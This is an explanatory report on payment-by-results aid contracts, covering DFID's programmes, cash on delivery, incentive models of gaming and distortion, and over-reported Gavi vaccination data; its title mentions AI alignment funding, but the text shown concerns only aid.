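# Payment by results in aid: gamed targets, risk aversion and neglected work, and what they imply for funding AI alignment research

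## What payment by results is and how donors have used it

Payment by results (PbR) is a way of funding aid in which the donor pays only once an independent party has verified an agreed result. The recipient therefore carries some of the risk of failure. Donors have paid this way for vaccinations, exam entries, medical procedures and jobs for trainees, under contracts with national governments, charities, private firms and single clinics. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), which was mainly responsible for the country's aid from 1997 to 2020, used PbR more than any other donor.

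In one payment by results contract, DFID offered the government of Ethiopia money for each additional student who sat the grade 10 exam, at the end of lower secondary school, and for each additional student who passed it. DFID's *Payment by Results*, a short briefing on the approach, puts the rate at £50 for a boy and £85 for a girl, rising to £75 and £100 for students from the "emerging" regions where schooling lagged. The rates were the same for sitting and for passing. DFID paid nothing in advance, capped the total at £30 million, and hired independent agents to check the figures and recommend a sum to pay. The Ethiopian government could decide how to get more children as far as the exam.

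### What makes a contract payment by results

Payment by results differs from ordinary aid in two ways, according to DFID's (2015) framework for evaluating such programmes. Payment depends on outputs or outcomes rather than actions, which moves risk to the recipient, and it depends on verification. Suppose a donor pays a contractor to train 500 teachers, and the contractor does so, but the pupils learn no more than before. The donor bears the loss, whereas the contractor would have borne it if the donor had promised to pay for pupils' learning. An independent check is needed because a recipient who counts the results it is paid for has a reason to overcount them.

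Funders do not use the term payment by results consistently. DFID's briefing listed a third element, the recipient's freedom to choose the method, which some contracts grant and others hardly do. Milestone payments, which are instalments released when a project reaches an agreed stage, are harder to classify. DFID's 2015 framework set PbR apart from payment for "inputs or milestones", yet its January 2014 slides, *Payment by Results*, had placed milestone payments on the same spectrum as the Ethiopian contract. The classification matters for researchers, whose funders often pay by milestone. Usage is also inconsistent within Britain. *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), from the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, gives the example of hospital tariffs that the health service calls payment by results although they pay for procedures carried out, whether or not the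 patient recovers.

A donor can pay at different points along the "results chain", the sequence from a project's money to the change it is meant to bring about. In 2014, DFID was preparing a scheme in Uganda against sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that passes from cattle to people and can kill them. The inputs are drugs and private vets' time, and the activity is treating the cattle. The output is the number of cattle treated. The outcome is a fall in the share of cattle carrying the parasite, which blood samples can show, and the impact is fewer people falling ill.

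A vet has almost complete control over how many animals get an injection, but disease prevalence also depends on whether infected cattle wander in from the next district, and human illness depends on many more factors. A donor that pays for results further along this chain gets closer to what it wants and leaves more room for a better method, but it makes the recipient's payment depend on things the recipient cannot control. DFID acknowledged this trade-off in its staff guide, *Designing and Delivering Payment by Results Programmes*. It noted that paying for a process gives the recipient more control but limits the possible gain in efficiency, while paying for an outcome invites innovation at higher risk. It also advised staff to expect a higher price from recipients who dislike risk.

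DFID sorted its contracts by who takes on that risk.

| Form | Who carries the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results-based aid | The recipient government | Ethiopia's exam payments |
| Results-based financing | A service provider, such as a charity, firm or clinic | Payments to health facilities in northern Uganda for better maternal and child health indicators |
| Development impact bond | An investor, who finances the work and gets repaid if it succeeds | The planned sleeping sickness scheme |

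Bond (2014), the network of British development charities, stressed in its guidance that a PbR supplier has to finance its activities before it is paid. A large contractor can borrow or draw on reserves, but a small charity may be unable to do either. Impact bonds exist to address this difficulty by having an investor provide the money upfront. In the Ugandan plan, investors stood to make a modest return if the outcomes were achieved and a significant loss if they were not.

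A simpler option is to put only part of the price at risk. DFID's 2014 strategy for payment by results, *Sharpening incentives to perform*, treated that share as a design choice, ranging from a small fraction to 100%. A contract with Rwanda for school completion made the whole sum depend on results, while in northern Uganda DFID supplied essential medicines and small seed grants up front. The donor keeps some risk whatever the share, since a minister still has to explain a failed programme to Parliament.

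Two contract terms, the threshold and the cap, also matter in practice. The threshold is the level of results above which payment starts. The donor wants to pay only for results that would not have happened anyway, so it has to estimate what would have happened without the payments, and in a country with poor records that can be largely guesswork. The cap limits the total the donor will pay, however good the results are. A recipient that reaches the cap has no further financial reason to improve, so DFID's guide recommended setting caps over several years and carrying unspent money forward.

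### Cash on delivery

The purest version of payment by results came from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. *Cash on Delivery* (Birdsall, Mahgoub and Savedoff, 2010) starts from the complaint that donors finance and track inputs because these are easy to count, and so end up buying things instead of development. It proposes a contract of about five years between a funder and a government, with five features.

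The funder pays for an outcome, preferably one that rises in small steps, so that payment can be proportional to progress rather than depend on a single target. The funder neither designs nor approves the programme, and the government may spend the money it earns on anything it likes. The funder also pays a third party to verify the government's figures. Both sides publish the contract, the results and the payments so that citizens can see how their government is doing. The money is additional to existing aid.

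Their worked example was primary schooling, with progress measured in "assessed completers", children enrolled in the last year of primary school who take an approved standardised test. The funder pays $20 for each assessed completer up to the number enrolled in the base year, and $200 for each one beyond it. If base-year enrolment was 100,000 and 110,000 children take the test, the government receives 100,000 × $20 plus 10,000 × $200, or $4 million. If only 90,000 take it, the government receives $1.8 million. The higher rate strongly rewards expansion, but a country whose completers fall far short of its base-year enrolment earns only $20 for each extra child until it closes the gap.

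The payment does not depend on the children's marks. Birdsall and colleagues chose this design because high stakes on test scores have led people all over the world to misreport them. They proposed publishing the scores instead, so that parents, journalists and the government's own officials could ask why some schools did badly. The contract therefore pays for children to take a test and relies on publicity to protect the quality of their learning. That protection is weaker than it may seem in a country where few people read the published scores or can act on them.

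*An Introduction to Cash on Delivery Aid for Funders* (Center for Global Development, 2014), by Rita Perakis and William Savedoff, argues that a poor government can pay for the work before the reward arrives because it already has schools, teachers, a budget and other donors. The new money rewards it for getting more out of them, so the payment need not cover the full cost of progress, as long as it is large enough to interest the recipient. Nancy Birdsall and Savedoff had earlier argued that the price should in principle reflect how much the funder values the outcome, since nobody knows in advance what it costs to reform a ministry.

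That argument appears in the Center for Global Development's *Preface to the second edition* of the book, dated December 2010. The two also explained there that they thought cash on delivery worth trying because "it creates a better relationship between funders and recipients", and not, as they believed some readers had assumed, because it gives a recipient country a stronger incentive. Under ordinary aid, as they described it, a government answers to its donors, submits plans for their approval, and can lose money because of an election in a country thousands of miles away. A cash on delivery contract legally binds the funder to a fixed price. The government then bears only the risk of failing to deliver, which it at least partly controls, and it answers mainly to its own citizens. They rejected most preconditions because requiring a plan or a set of financial controls before signing would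 bring back the old relationship. They thought a contract needed only a good measure of progress and a credible way to verify it.

DFID's reasoning was different, as the title of its strategy shows. Its guide told staff that, in theory, PbR works "through incentive effects". The two accounts overlap, but they call for different contracts. If PbR works through incentives, the size of the payment and the quality of the measure are the main concerns, whereas if it works by changing the relationship between donor and recipient, the first concern is whether the donor has really stepped back. The Center for Global Development regarded the Ethiopian pilot as the first programme directly inspired by its model. However, in *Payment by results in international development*, a review of DFID's first decade with the approach, Clist (2018) doubted that any donor had yet tried the full design.

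### How far donors took it up

Clist, following the researcher Rosalind Eyben, dates the first PbR aid programme to 2008, when the World Bank set up a fund for health results with British and Norwegian money. He adds that the idea spread during and after the financial crisis, when donors had to defend aid budgets to sceptical taxpayers. Paying only for proven results appeals to voters, whether or not it helps the recipient. The approach also fitted wider British policy. A 2011 government white paper made PbR central to public service reform, and welfare-to-work firms and a prison pilot were soon working on similar terms.

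Justine Greening, then the Secretary of State for International Development, published DFID's PbR strategy in June 2014. She wrote that she wanted PbR to be a major part of how the department worked, and that it would make the development budget "go much further". Her officials expected that sharing risk would make implementers perform better, freedom to choose their methods would let them innovate, publishing results would make everyone easier to hold to account, and providers would have to study what was working. They promised to make PbR "business as usual" in contracts with suppliers and to try it in agriculture and private sector development.

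DFID's strategy described the evidence for payment by results (PbR) as being at an early stage, and a DFID briefing called PbR "largely an unproven tool". The strategy also identified cases where PbR would be the wrong approach. A sharper incentive will not help if nobody can measure the result at reasonable cost, or if a missing technology or a shortage of cash is holding the programme back.

By 2016, according to Clist, DFID had 19 programmes with a PbR element, worth £2.2 billion over their lifetimes. Only about 30% of that, or roughly £660 million spread over several years, depended on results. DFID's annual budget was then £9.9 billion, so most British aid remained outside these programmes. The National Audit Office had reported the same number of projects and the same total a year earlier, and found that the share of a contract that depended on results ranged from 9% to 100%. Other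 counts differ, largely because people defined PbR differently. In its 2014 strategy, DFID reported 21 outcome-based programmes under way, and said that 71% of the service contracts it issued centrally had some element of payment for performance.

Other donors mostly ran pilots. The World Bank created a lending instrument, Program-for-Results, the Asian Development Bank set up a similar one, and Norway paid for reductions in deforestation. In 2015 the head of the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, committed it to a cash on delivery pilot, according to the Center for Global Development's *Outcome-Based Aid*.

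By then, enthusiasm in London had cooled, or at least met more resistance. In March 2017 the International Development Committee, a committee of MPs, warned in *UK aid* that strict rules and targets, including those on PbR, could damage effective development and lead to perverse outcomes. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid, reviewed how DFID bought services from commercial firms. It judged the department's use of PbR contracts "appropriately cautious" and urged the department not to suppress innovation.

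In September 2020 the government merged DFID with the Foreign Office to form the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. In February 2025 it announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. The 2016 figures are therefore a poor guide to what Britain pays for by results today. The instruments DFID championed are still in use. Program-for-Results, which had eight approved projects in early 2014, is now one of the World Bank's standard ways of lending. Outcomes funds, such as the Education Outcomes Fund hosted by UNICEF, pool money from several funders to pay for results under many contracts.

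### Four ways it can go wrong

Critics of PbR tend to say that recipients "game" it, but they use the word for several different things. A remedy for one may have no effect on another.

Gaming, in the strict sense, means raising the measure that determines payment without advancing the underlying goal. For example, a district official might report vaccinations that no nurse gave, which a good audit can catch.

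An audit will not catch effort distortion, because the reported figures are true. A clinic that earns a fee for each birth may move its best nurse to the maternity ward and leave patients with diabetes to wait. Everyone is working hard and honestly, but they shift their effort towards the work that earns a fee, even where the other work is worth more. In its 2015 framework, DFID drew on a study by Clist and Arjan Verschoor to suggest that distortion was more likely than gaming. Distortion is also harder to see, since the donor is measuring births and may not be measuring anything else.

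Cherry picking means serving the people or places where the paid result is easiest to achieve. The National Audit Office described the risk in Britain's welfare-to-work schemes, where a firm paid for each person it places in a job has reason to help the nearly employable and neglect, or "park", the rest. Donors can respond by paying more for hard cases, as DFID did in Ethiopia for girls and for the emerging regions, but they then have to guess how much harder those cases are.

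Excessive caution comes more from the financial risk than from the measure. For example, a charity might stand to lose a tenth of its income if girls' reading scores do not rise. It can use an untested teaching method that might double the gains or fail, or a familiar one that will probably produce a small gain. It chooses the familiar one, without cheating or neglecting any pupils. The donor let the charity choose its methods in the hope that it would develop new ones, but the payment terms have made trying them riskier.

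## How paying for a measure changes behaviour: the incentive model

Economists studied these problems on farms and in firms long before donors began to pay by results. A landowner who takes a share of the crop wants the tenant to work hard but cannot watch every field, and a donor funding a distant ministry or charity is in much the same position. *The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results* (Clist and Verschoor, 2014), which DFID funded, applies the theory to aid using two models from *Incentives in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1998). In the principal-agent model, the donor can measure the result it wants, while in the multitask model it cannot and has to pay for a proxy.

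### Paying for the goal itself

Suppose the donor (the principal) wants a result it can count, y, and the recipient (the agent) chooses how much effort, a, to put into it. Luck also plays a part, so y = a + ε, where ε stands for everything outside the recipient's control. The donor sees y but not a, and pays

w = s + by

where s is a fixed sum and b is the bonus rate, the amount the donor pays for each unit of the result. With b at zero, the contract is an ordinary grant. With b at one, and each unit worth 1 to the donor, the recipient collects the full value of whatever it adds. A recipient that weighs the bonus against the cost of effort will work harder as b rises. The fixed sum has no such effect, since the recipient gets it either way, but the donor can use it to make the contract worth signing.

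A higher b also ties more of the recipient's income to luck. Clist (2016), in *Payment By Results In Development Aid*, gives the example of a recipient with a 50% chance of earning $10 million. A recipient indifferent to risk would value that chance at $5 million, but most aid recipients dislike risk and would value it at less. The donor has to make up the difference, which economists call a risk premium. Small organisations usually need a larger premium, because one contract is a larger share of their budget. Any recipient will also value the payment less because it arrives after the work.

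Clist and Dercon (2014), in *12 Principles for Payment By Results (PbR) In International Development*, concluded that moving risk to a recipient is a drawback, which a donor should accept only to get extra effort from the recipient. A donor with projects all over the world can absorb a failure more easily than any of its recipients can. Their conclusion runs against some of the official enthusiasm for sharing risk. They imagined a government that invests heavily in vaccination just before exceptional rains ruin crops and block roads. It loses income from the harvest and its vaccination payments in the same year.

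In the principal-agent model, payment by results suits a fairly narrow range of cases. If the donor can observe the work directly, it can pay for the work instead and avoid the risk premium. If the result depends mostly on luck, the donor will often reward idle recipients and penalise hard-working ones, and the bonus will have to be large to have any effect.

### Paying for a stand-in

Donors can rarely measure everything they want. A donor that pays a government for each child who completes school is really hoping for an educated and productive workforce. Call that underlying goal y, and the number of completers p, the paid measure. The contract becomes

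w = s + bp

In Clist and Verschoor's example, the government can do two things. It can improve teaching (a₁), or it can crack down on dropping out and repeating a year (a₂), even where a child would gain from repeating. Leaving luck aside for the moment,

p = a₁ + 2a₂

y = 2a₁ + a₂

A unit of the crackdown costs the same as a unit of better teaching, but adds twice as much to completion and half as much to the workforce.

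Clist and Verschoor did not specify that cost. To work out the best bonus, suppose it is (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so that each further unit of either action is harder than the last. This formula and all the calculations that follow from it are additions to the published example.

The government earns b for a unit of teaching and 2b for a unit of the crackdown. It expands each until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which gives a₁ = b and a₂ = 2b. The workforce then gains 2b + 2b = 4b, at a cost of (b² + 4b²)/2 = 2.5b². The net value, which the donor and government can divide through the fixed sum, is 4b − 2.5b². It reaches its maximum of 1.6 at b = 0.8. If the donor could choose the two actions itself, it would pick a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, for a net value of 2.5.

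| | Teaching (a₁) | Crackdown (a₂) | Completion (p) | Workforce (y) | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| b = 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| b = 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |

Completion is 4 both under the best choice and with a bonus of b = 0.8, so a donor who looks only at completion cannot tell whether a government has built up its teaching or mostly stopped children leaving. Doubling the bonus to 1.6 doubles completion and also improves the workforce, but the extra effort required cancels out the entire gain. With a larger bonus, the donor and the government would be worse off than with no bonus.

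### Fit and correlation

The loss in this example occurs because the actions that raise the paid measure are not quite those that advance the underlying goal. This report calls the match between the two sets of actions "fit". Clist and Verschoor call it "alignment", but they also use that word for how far donor and recipient want the same thing.

Fit has a geometric meaning. On a chart with teaching along the bottom and the crackdown up the side, draw one arrow from the origin to (2, 1), the mix that best advances the workforce, and another to (1, 2), the mix that best raises completion. The cosine of the angle between them is

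cos θ = (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8

This cosine equals the best bonus because the two arrows are the same length. If the arrows pointed the same way, the cosine would be 1 and the donor could safely pay the full value of each unit. The cosine would be 0 if they were at right angles, and the donor should then pay nothing for p. The square of the cosine, 0.64, is the share of the possible value that the best bonus achieves (1.6 out of 2.5).

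A difference in scale does much less harm than a poor fit. Suppose the measure were p = a₁ + a₂/2, so that each action raised p half as much as it raised y. The donor could set b at 2 and get exactly the best choice. Changing b can't correct a poor fit, because it changes teaching and the crackdown in the same proportion.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) argues that a measure's past correlation with the goal is the wrong test of whether to pay for it. Suppose a hundred districts, some with more resources than others, all divide their effort equally between teaching and preventing dropout. In a district that puts k units into each, completion and the workforce gain are both 3k, so the two are perfectly correlated across districts. Then the donor starts paying 0.8 for each unit of completion, and a district puts twice as much effort into preventing dropout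 as into teaching. Its completion figure is 4, so the donor would infer a workforce gain of 4, but the true gain is 3.2. The donor could not have predicted this gap from the old records, because no district had previously had a reason to favour preventing dropout.

Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, paid its secretaries by the keystroke until it discovered that they were spending lunchtimes tapping a single key. Keystrokes had probably been a good guide to their output before the company paid for them. This was gaming in the strict sense, but a measure can also stop being a good guide when the recipient is honest. Clist and Dercon give the example of teachers' absences, which tend to go with low motivation and poor learning. If a government were paid to reduce absence, it might punish absent teachers and get them back into class no more motivated than before.

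Economists call this general point Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Clist cites a test of it by Courty and Marschke (2008), who found that measures tracked the true goal less closely once rewards were attached to them. The law is a little too sweeping, since a measure that matched the goal perfectly would still be good after it became a target. But it does mean that a donor should not judge whether a contract has worked by the paid measure alone. For schools, Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, recommended a separate test with no stakes attached, so that teachers would have no reason to coach their pupils for it.

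The length of a contract also affects fit. Better teaching may take years to raise completion rates, whereas a ban on repeating a year can raise them almost at once. If the contract ends before better teaching affects completion, the measure in the example becomes p = 2a₂, and the cosine falls from 0.8 to about 0.45. A donor that can commit money for only two or three years may therefore be better off paying for something closer to the work itself.

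### How risk and shared goals change the best bonus

Baker described performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk, and the example has so far had only the distortion. Now let luck affect completion, with variance σ², and let r stand for how strongly the government dislikes risk. In the standard version of the model, the risk premium is half of r times the variance of the government's income, or rσ²b²/2. Subtracting it from the net value moves the best bonus to

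b = 4 / (5 + rσ²)

With rσ² at zero, this is again 0.8. With rσ² at 5, it halves to 0.4, and the net value also halves, to 0.8. So a donor can have good reason to keep a bonus small even if it has chosen the measure well.

Evidence from outside aid gives this part of the theory only weak support. If it were right, employers would use less incentive pay where results depend more on luck. According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), studies of executive pay, sharecropping and franchising have not consistently found this pattern, and some have found the opposite. One possible reason is that an employer in an uncertain business often does not know what to tell people to do, and so has more to gain from paying for results.

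Recipients of aid also differ from the agent in the textbook, who cares only about money and effort. A health charity wants children to be healthy whether or not anyone pays it a bonus. Let m stand for shared goals, meaning how much the recipient values y for its own sake, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the donor does). Leaving risk out again, a recipient that maximises my + bp minus its costs will choose a₁ = 2m + b and a₂ = m + 2b. The best bonus is then

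b = 0.8(1 − m)

This extension is also not part of Clist and Verschoor's example, but it follows their reasoning. A recipient with m = 1 makes the best choice without a bonus, so the bonus should be zero. With m = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.4, which raises the net value from 1.875 to 2.275. If the donor overlooked the recipient's commitment and offered 0.8, the net value would be 1.875, the same as with a plain grant, and the donor would also have paid for verification.

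Clist and Verschoor thought DFID's early draft criteria were backwards in listing shared priorities as a reason to use payment by results. DFID argued that a committed recipient is less likely to game the measure. That is true, but a committed recipient also needs the bonus less, and Clist and Verschoor thought it hard to find a level of commitment high enough to prevent gaming but low enough for the money to matter. They found the Center for Global Development's approach, which did not require shared priorities, more credible. Clist and Dercon later left the question open, because a government that already partly agrees with the donor may be the most willing to shift its priorities in response to a modest payment.

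It may also matter which part of the goal the recipient cares about. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, modelled a manager who divides a company's resources between profit, which is fairly easy to measure, and social impact, which is not. Tying the manager's pay strongly to profit leads them to neglect impact. The company can do better by appointing someone who cares more about impact than its owners do and tying that person's pay strongly to profit. However, a manager who cares too much about impact would also do harm.

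The school example works similarly. If a government places no value on completion but values each unit of better teaching at 1.5, a completion bonus of 0.5 would lead it to choose a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, which achieves the full net value of 2.5. (The bonus here is lower than 0.8, whereas in the company model it rises with the manager's bias, because that manager divides a single resource.) A donor might therefore look for recipients who are devoted to what it cannot measure, provided it can tell real devotion from a well-written proposal.

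The recipient's incentive may be stronger or weaker than the rate in the contract suggests. Clist points out that other funders may treat success on the paid measure as a sign of general competence, so that good results bring in more than the contract pays. People also tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and putting even 5% of a budget at risk could change behaviour considerably. But donors have a long record of failing to withhold aid from poor countries that don't meet their conditions, and a government that expects to get the same money through another programme has little reason to respond to the bonus.

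### Tasks that compete for attention

In the worked example, each action has a separate cost, so paying for completion never reduces teaching. Teaching rises with b, though more slowly than the crackdown. But real ministries and clinics have limited staff, so time spent on one task is taken from others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built their model around this competition for attention. In one of their cases, a homeowner hires a builder and can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The job is worthless if the builder gives these no attention. A builder who earns a bonus for speed will put everything into speed, so the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. More generally, the harder it is to measure the other tasks that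 compete for someone's time, the weaker the incentive on the measurable task should be. Prendergast (1999) noted the resulting prediction that employers will seldom use explicit performance contracts for complex jobs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's result assumes that workers willingly do a certain amount without a bonus and, up to that limit, are content to divide their time as the employer wishes. A fixed wage then buys a reasonable amount of work on the tasks the employer wants done. This assumption probably holds for many nurses and charity workers, but not for a contractor who does nothing without a bonus.

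Neal argued the opposite, according to Clist and Verschoor. If people are doing very little to begin with, a bonus can displace little good work, and the extra effort can outweigh the distortion. Clist and Verschoor mention Indian schools, where teachers were so often absent that researchers judged effort to be very low. The model gives Neal's argument some support. Suppose, as with the typists, that p = a₁ + a₂ but y = a₁, so that a₂ is wasted. With the same costs as before, the best bonus is still 0.5, even though half of the effort it produces is useless.

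Neal assumed that people grow more reluctant to depart from the norms of their job the further they stray, so a nurse whom a donor pays only for tuberculosis vaccinations will still treat malaria to some basic standard. A bonus can distort the work more where these norms are weak, but there is also less good work to lose. The case for paying a poorly performing recipient is therefore strongest where the donor is confident that the paid work is itself worth having.

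Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested dividing up the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest on a fixed wage. A donor could likewise pay a contractor for each vaccination and support the clinics' general care through a grant. It could not divide the work this way in a national school system, because the same teachers both keep children in class and teach them.

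### Leaving the measure unannounced

A funder can also reward good work without saying in advance how it will judge that work. Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argued in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* that contracts are often deliberately vague. If the parties cannot verify some parts of the work, it may be best to leave some of the verifiable parts unspecified too.

Clist applied this to a donor that wants better government. Every available indicator is flawed. A regime can hold sham elections if the donor pays for elections, or hire a compliant auditor if the donor pays for clean accounts. If the donor instead names no indicator and says that future aid will depend on how well the country has been run, the regime cannot tell which signs the donor will look at, so its best response is to govern better. This works only if the donor judges well and makes aid decisions often enough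 for the next one to matter to the regime.

Exams work on a similar principle, since pupils who do not know the questions have to revise the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when hiding the criteria helps. In their model, an agent has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer does not. If the employer announces how much each task counts, the agent neglects the harder one. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random, after the work is done, between two pay formulas that each give more weight to a different task. An agent who dislikes risk will then spread effort across both tasks as insurance.

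Hiding the formula exposes the agent to more risk, for which the agent wants compensation. Ederer and colleagues found that an open formula is better if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, does not much mind risk, or works for someone who has little need for balance between the tasks. A hidden formula can be better if the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, or if the agent is very averse to risk and the measures are accurate.

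All of this is hard to combine with payment by results as donors practise it. Cash on delivery depends on a published contract and a fixed price, and a donor that keeps its criteria secret can offer neither. A small charity would also find it hard to borrow against a payment that depends on whether the funder is pleased.

### What payment does to motivation, and to who applies

The calculations above treat the recipient's commitment, m, as fixed, but some economists and psychologists think payment can reduce it. When day-care centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the staff and now saw lateness as something they could buy. In a laboratory experiment by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), people who set a minimum level of effort for their partner got less effort than those who chose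 not to, apparently because the partner took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Clist warns that most of this research concerns individuals, and that organisations may behave differently.

In the school example, a recipient with m = 0.5 produces a net value of 1.875 under a plain grant and 2.275 with the best bonus of 0.4. If the bonus erodes the recipient's commitment, the donor still gains from using it unless m drops below about 0.24, roughly half its original level. The larger danger comes after the contract ends. Clist and Dercon cite evidence that eroded motivation does not return when the payments stop, and a recipient left with m = 0.24 and no bonus would produce only about 1.06.

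Payment by results may also change which organisations apply. Output at an American firm that fitted car windscreens rose by 44% after a switch to piece rates, and Lazear (2000) attributed much of the rise to slower workers leaving and faster ones arriving. In that job, the measure nearly matches the goal. Where the match is poor, Clist and Verschoor expect the contracts to attract organisations that are good at improving the measure, and they expect the less scrupulous to make the most competitive bids. An experiment in Indonesia by Banuri and Keefer (2016) offers some support, because higher pay attracted people who cared less about the mission.

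In the same example, a recipient with m = 0 that is offered a bonus of 0.8 has 1.6 left after its costs. A recipient with m = 0.5 does far more for the workforce (5.7 against 3.2) but has only 0.975 left, because it puts in effort that the bonus does not repay. The uncommitted bidder can therefore ask for a smaller fixed sum and still make as much money. A committed charity might accept a smaller margin because it values the work, but only while its reserves last. A donor that awards contracts mainly on price, and then checks only the paid measure, could replace its better partners with worse ones.

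## When the paid measure improves and the goal does not

To find out whether a rise in the paid measure reflects real progress, someone has to measure the goal separately. Researchers and evaluators did this for a few programmes that DFID funded. Researchers used household surveys to check how many children governments had actually immunised under a scheme run by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Evaluators estimated how many pupils in Ethiopia and Rwanda would have sat their exams without a contract, and compared parts of Pakistan with and without a reproductive health programme.

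Reported results improved in all four programmes, but the independent evidence was much less encouraging. Some officials may have inflated their figures on purpose, while others may have unintentionally let errors build up in their favour. A few indicators could not have shown real progress even if people had reported them honestly.

### Gavi's payments for vaccination

Gavi began work in 2000, pooling money from public and private donors mainly to buy vaccines for poor countries. Under a performance scheme, it also paid governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Health officials call this DTP3 and often use it to judge how well a country's immunisation programme is working. Gavi counted the children using the governments' own administrative records, which add up reports from health centres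 and other providers.

In December 2008, Stephen Lim, Christopher Murray and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* comparing official immunization records with household surveys, in which interviewers ask mothers and other carers which injections their children have had. The main figures appear in the University of Washington's press release on the study, *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008).

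| | Official reports | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Global DTP3 coverage, 1999 | 81% | 69% |
| Global DTP3 coverage, 2006 | 90% | 74% |
| Additional children immunised in countries in the scheme | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Performance payments | $290 million (paid) | $150 million (due) |

If the surveys were right, Gavi paid about $39 for each additional child instead of $20. Of the 51 countries in the scheme, six overstated the number of additional children by a factor of four, ten by a factor of more than two, and 23 by a factor of less than two. Eight understated it, which a government trying to cheat would be unlikely to do. In Niger and Mali, coverage was almost 100% in official figures but closer to 50% in the surveys.

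Sandefur and Glassman (2015) built on this work in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, using African data, and also concluded that governments had misreported vaccination rates to a donor that paid for them. Their summary, the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, reported that this inflated DTP3 coverage estimates by 5% across 41 African countries.

An error that small could still lead to an overpayment of $140 million, because Gavi was paying for the increase in coverage, and a slight error in the level can be a large error in the increase. Suppose coverage rises from 60% to 65%, and a government that used to report accurately now overstates it by 5%. It reports 68.25%, a gain of 8.25 points instead of the true 5, so the donor pays 65% too much.

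A gap between the two sources does not prove that payment distorted the official figures. In a reply to the *Lancet* study, a Center for Global Development commentator pointed out that survey estimates were already known to be systematically lower than administrative ones. The surveys also differ in the quality of their questions. Another Center for Global Development comment proposed that researchers rate each survey's accuracy and check whether the gap is wider for the more accurate surveys. A wider gap there would strengthen the case against the official figures.

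Lim's main evidence that payment mattered was a clear correlation between when the gaps started to widen and when Gavi started funding the countries concerned. But official figures for several other vaccines exceed survey estimates by about as much as the DTP3 figures do, even though the $20 depended on DTP3 alone. This suggests that poor record-keeping accounts for a good part of the gap, though the payment could also have inflated the other figures, since a clinic that exaggerates its DTP3 numbers may exaggerate the rest of its report.

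Official vaccination figures have also become more optimistic over time. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF review each government's figures and adjust those they do not believe. According to the Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*, their average adjustment for low-income countries was less than one percentage point in 1999, but by 2017 they were cutting these countries' figures by an average of six points. The researchers did not know why, and acknowledged that the two agencies might simply have become stricter.

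### Inflated on purpose or by accident

Murray said that performance payments will always create an incentive to over-report progress, "either intentionally or unintentionally". Lim suggested that over-reporting might happen because health centres record injections wrongly or incompletely, or because health workers feel pressure to meet their supervisors' targets.

Figures can also drift upwards without anyone falsifying them. Clist, in *What works for Payment by Results Mechanisms in DFID Programmes* (2017), noted that the same bias would appear if officials were more likely to check figures that looked especially low. Suppose true vaccination coverage is 70% in each of ten equally large districts. Five districts report 80% by mistake and five report 60%, so the national average is correct. The ministry then checks and corrects the five low figures, but sees no reason to check the high ones.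 Although every correction was justified, the national figure rises to 75%, and the country is paid for children who were not vaccinated.

An audit for forged records would find none in this case. The remedy is to recheck a random sample of districts, so that high figures get as much scrutiny as low ones. Clist mentioned a second innocent cause, counting too many easy-to-reach places. Rechecking the figures from those places would not help, because they are accurate.

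Sandefur and Glassman found that national governments had themselves received exaggerated figures from the people who run local services. They compared official school enrolment with 46 surveys in 21 African countries, and found that the average rise in enrolment was about a third higher in the official data. The gap between the two sources was 2.4 percentage points before countries abolished school fees and grew by roughly ten points afterwards. In Kenya and Rwanda, the gap opened when the central government took over school funding from parents and began paying schools a grant for each pupil, which gave schools a reason to report pupils they did not have. A ministry may believe the inflated numbers it passes on to a donor, so a donor that suspects only the ministry will miss misreporting by schools.

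Replacing self-reported data with audited data also makes progress harder to measure. Clist observed that part of the appeal of the old records is that they go back for years, so a donor can compare new results with earlier ones. A heavily audited figure would be a new measure with no history. If a country's old records overstated coverage by ten points, and true coverage then rose by ten points, an accurate new count would show no progress, and the government would lose the payment it had earned.

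### Did Gavi raise vaccination rates?

Even with accurate counting, a donor needs to know whether the payments caused more children to receive vaccines. In *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (2015), Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues used Gavi's eligibility rule to estimate the effect of its support. At first, countries qualified if their national income was no more than $1,000 a head in 1998. Countries just below that line should have been much like those just above it, apart from Gavi's support, so higher vaccination rates just below the line would be a sign that the support worked. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

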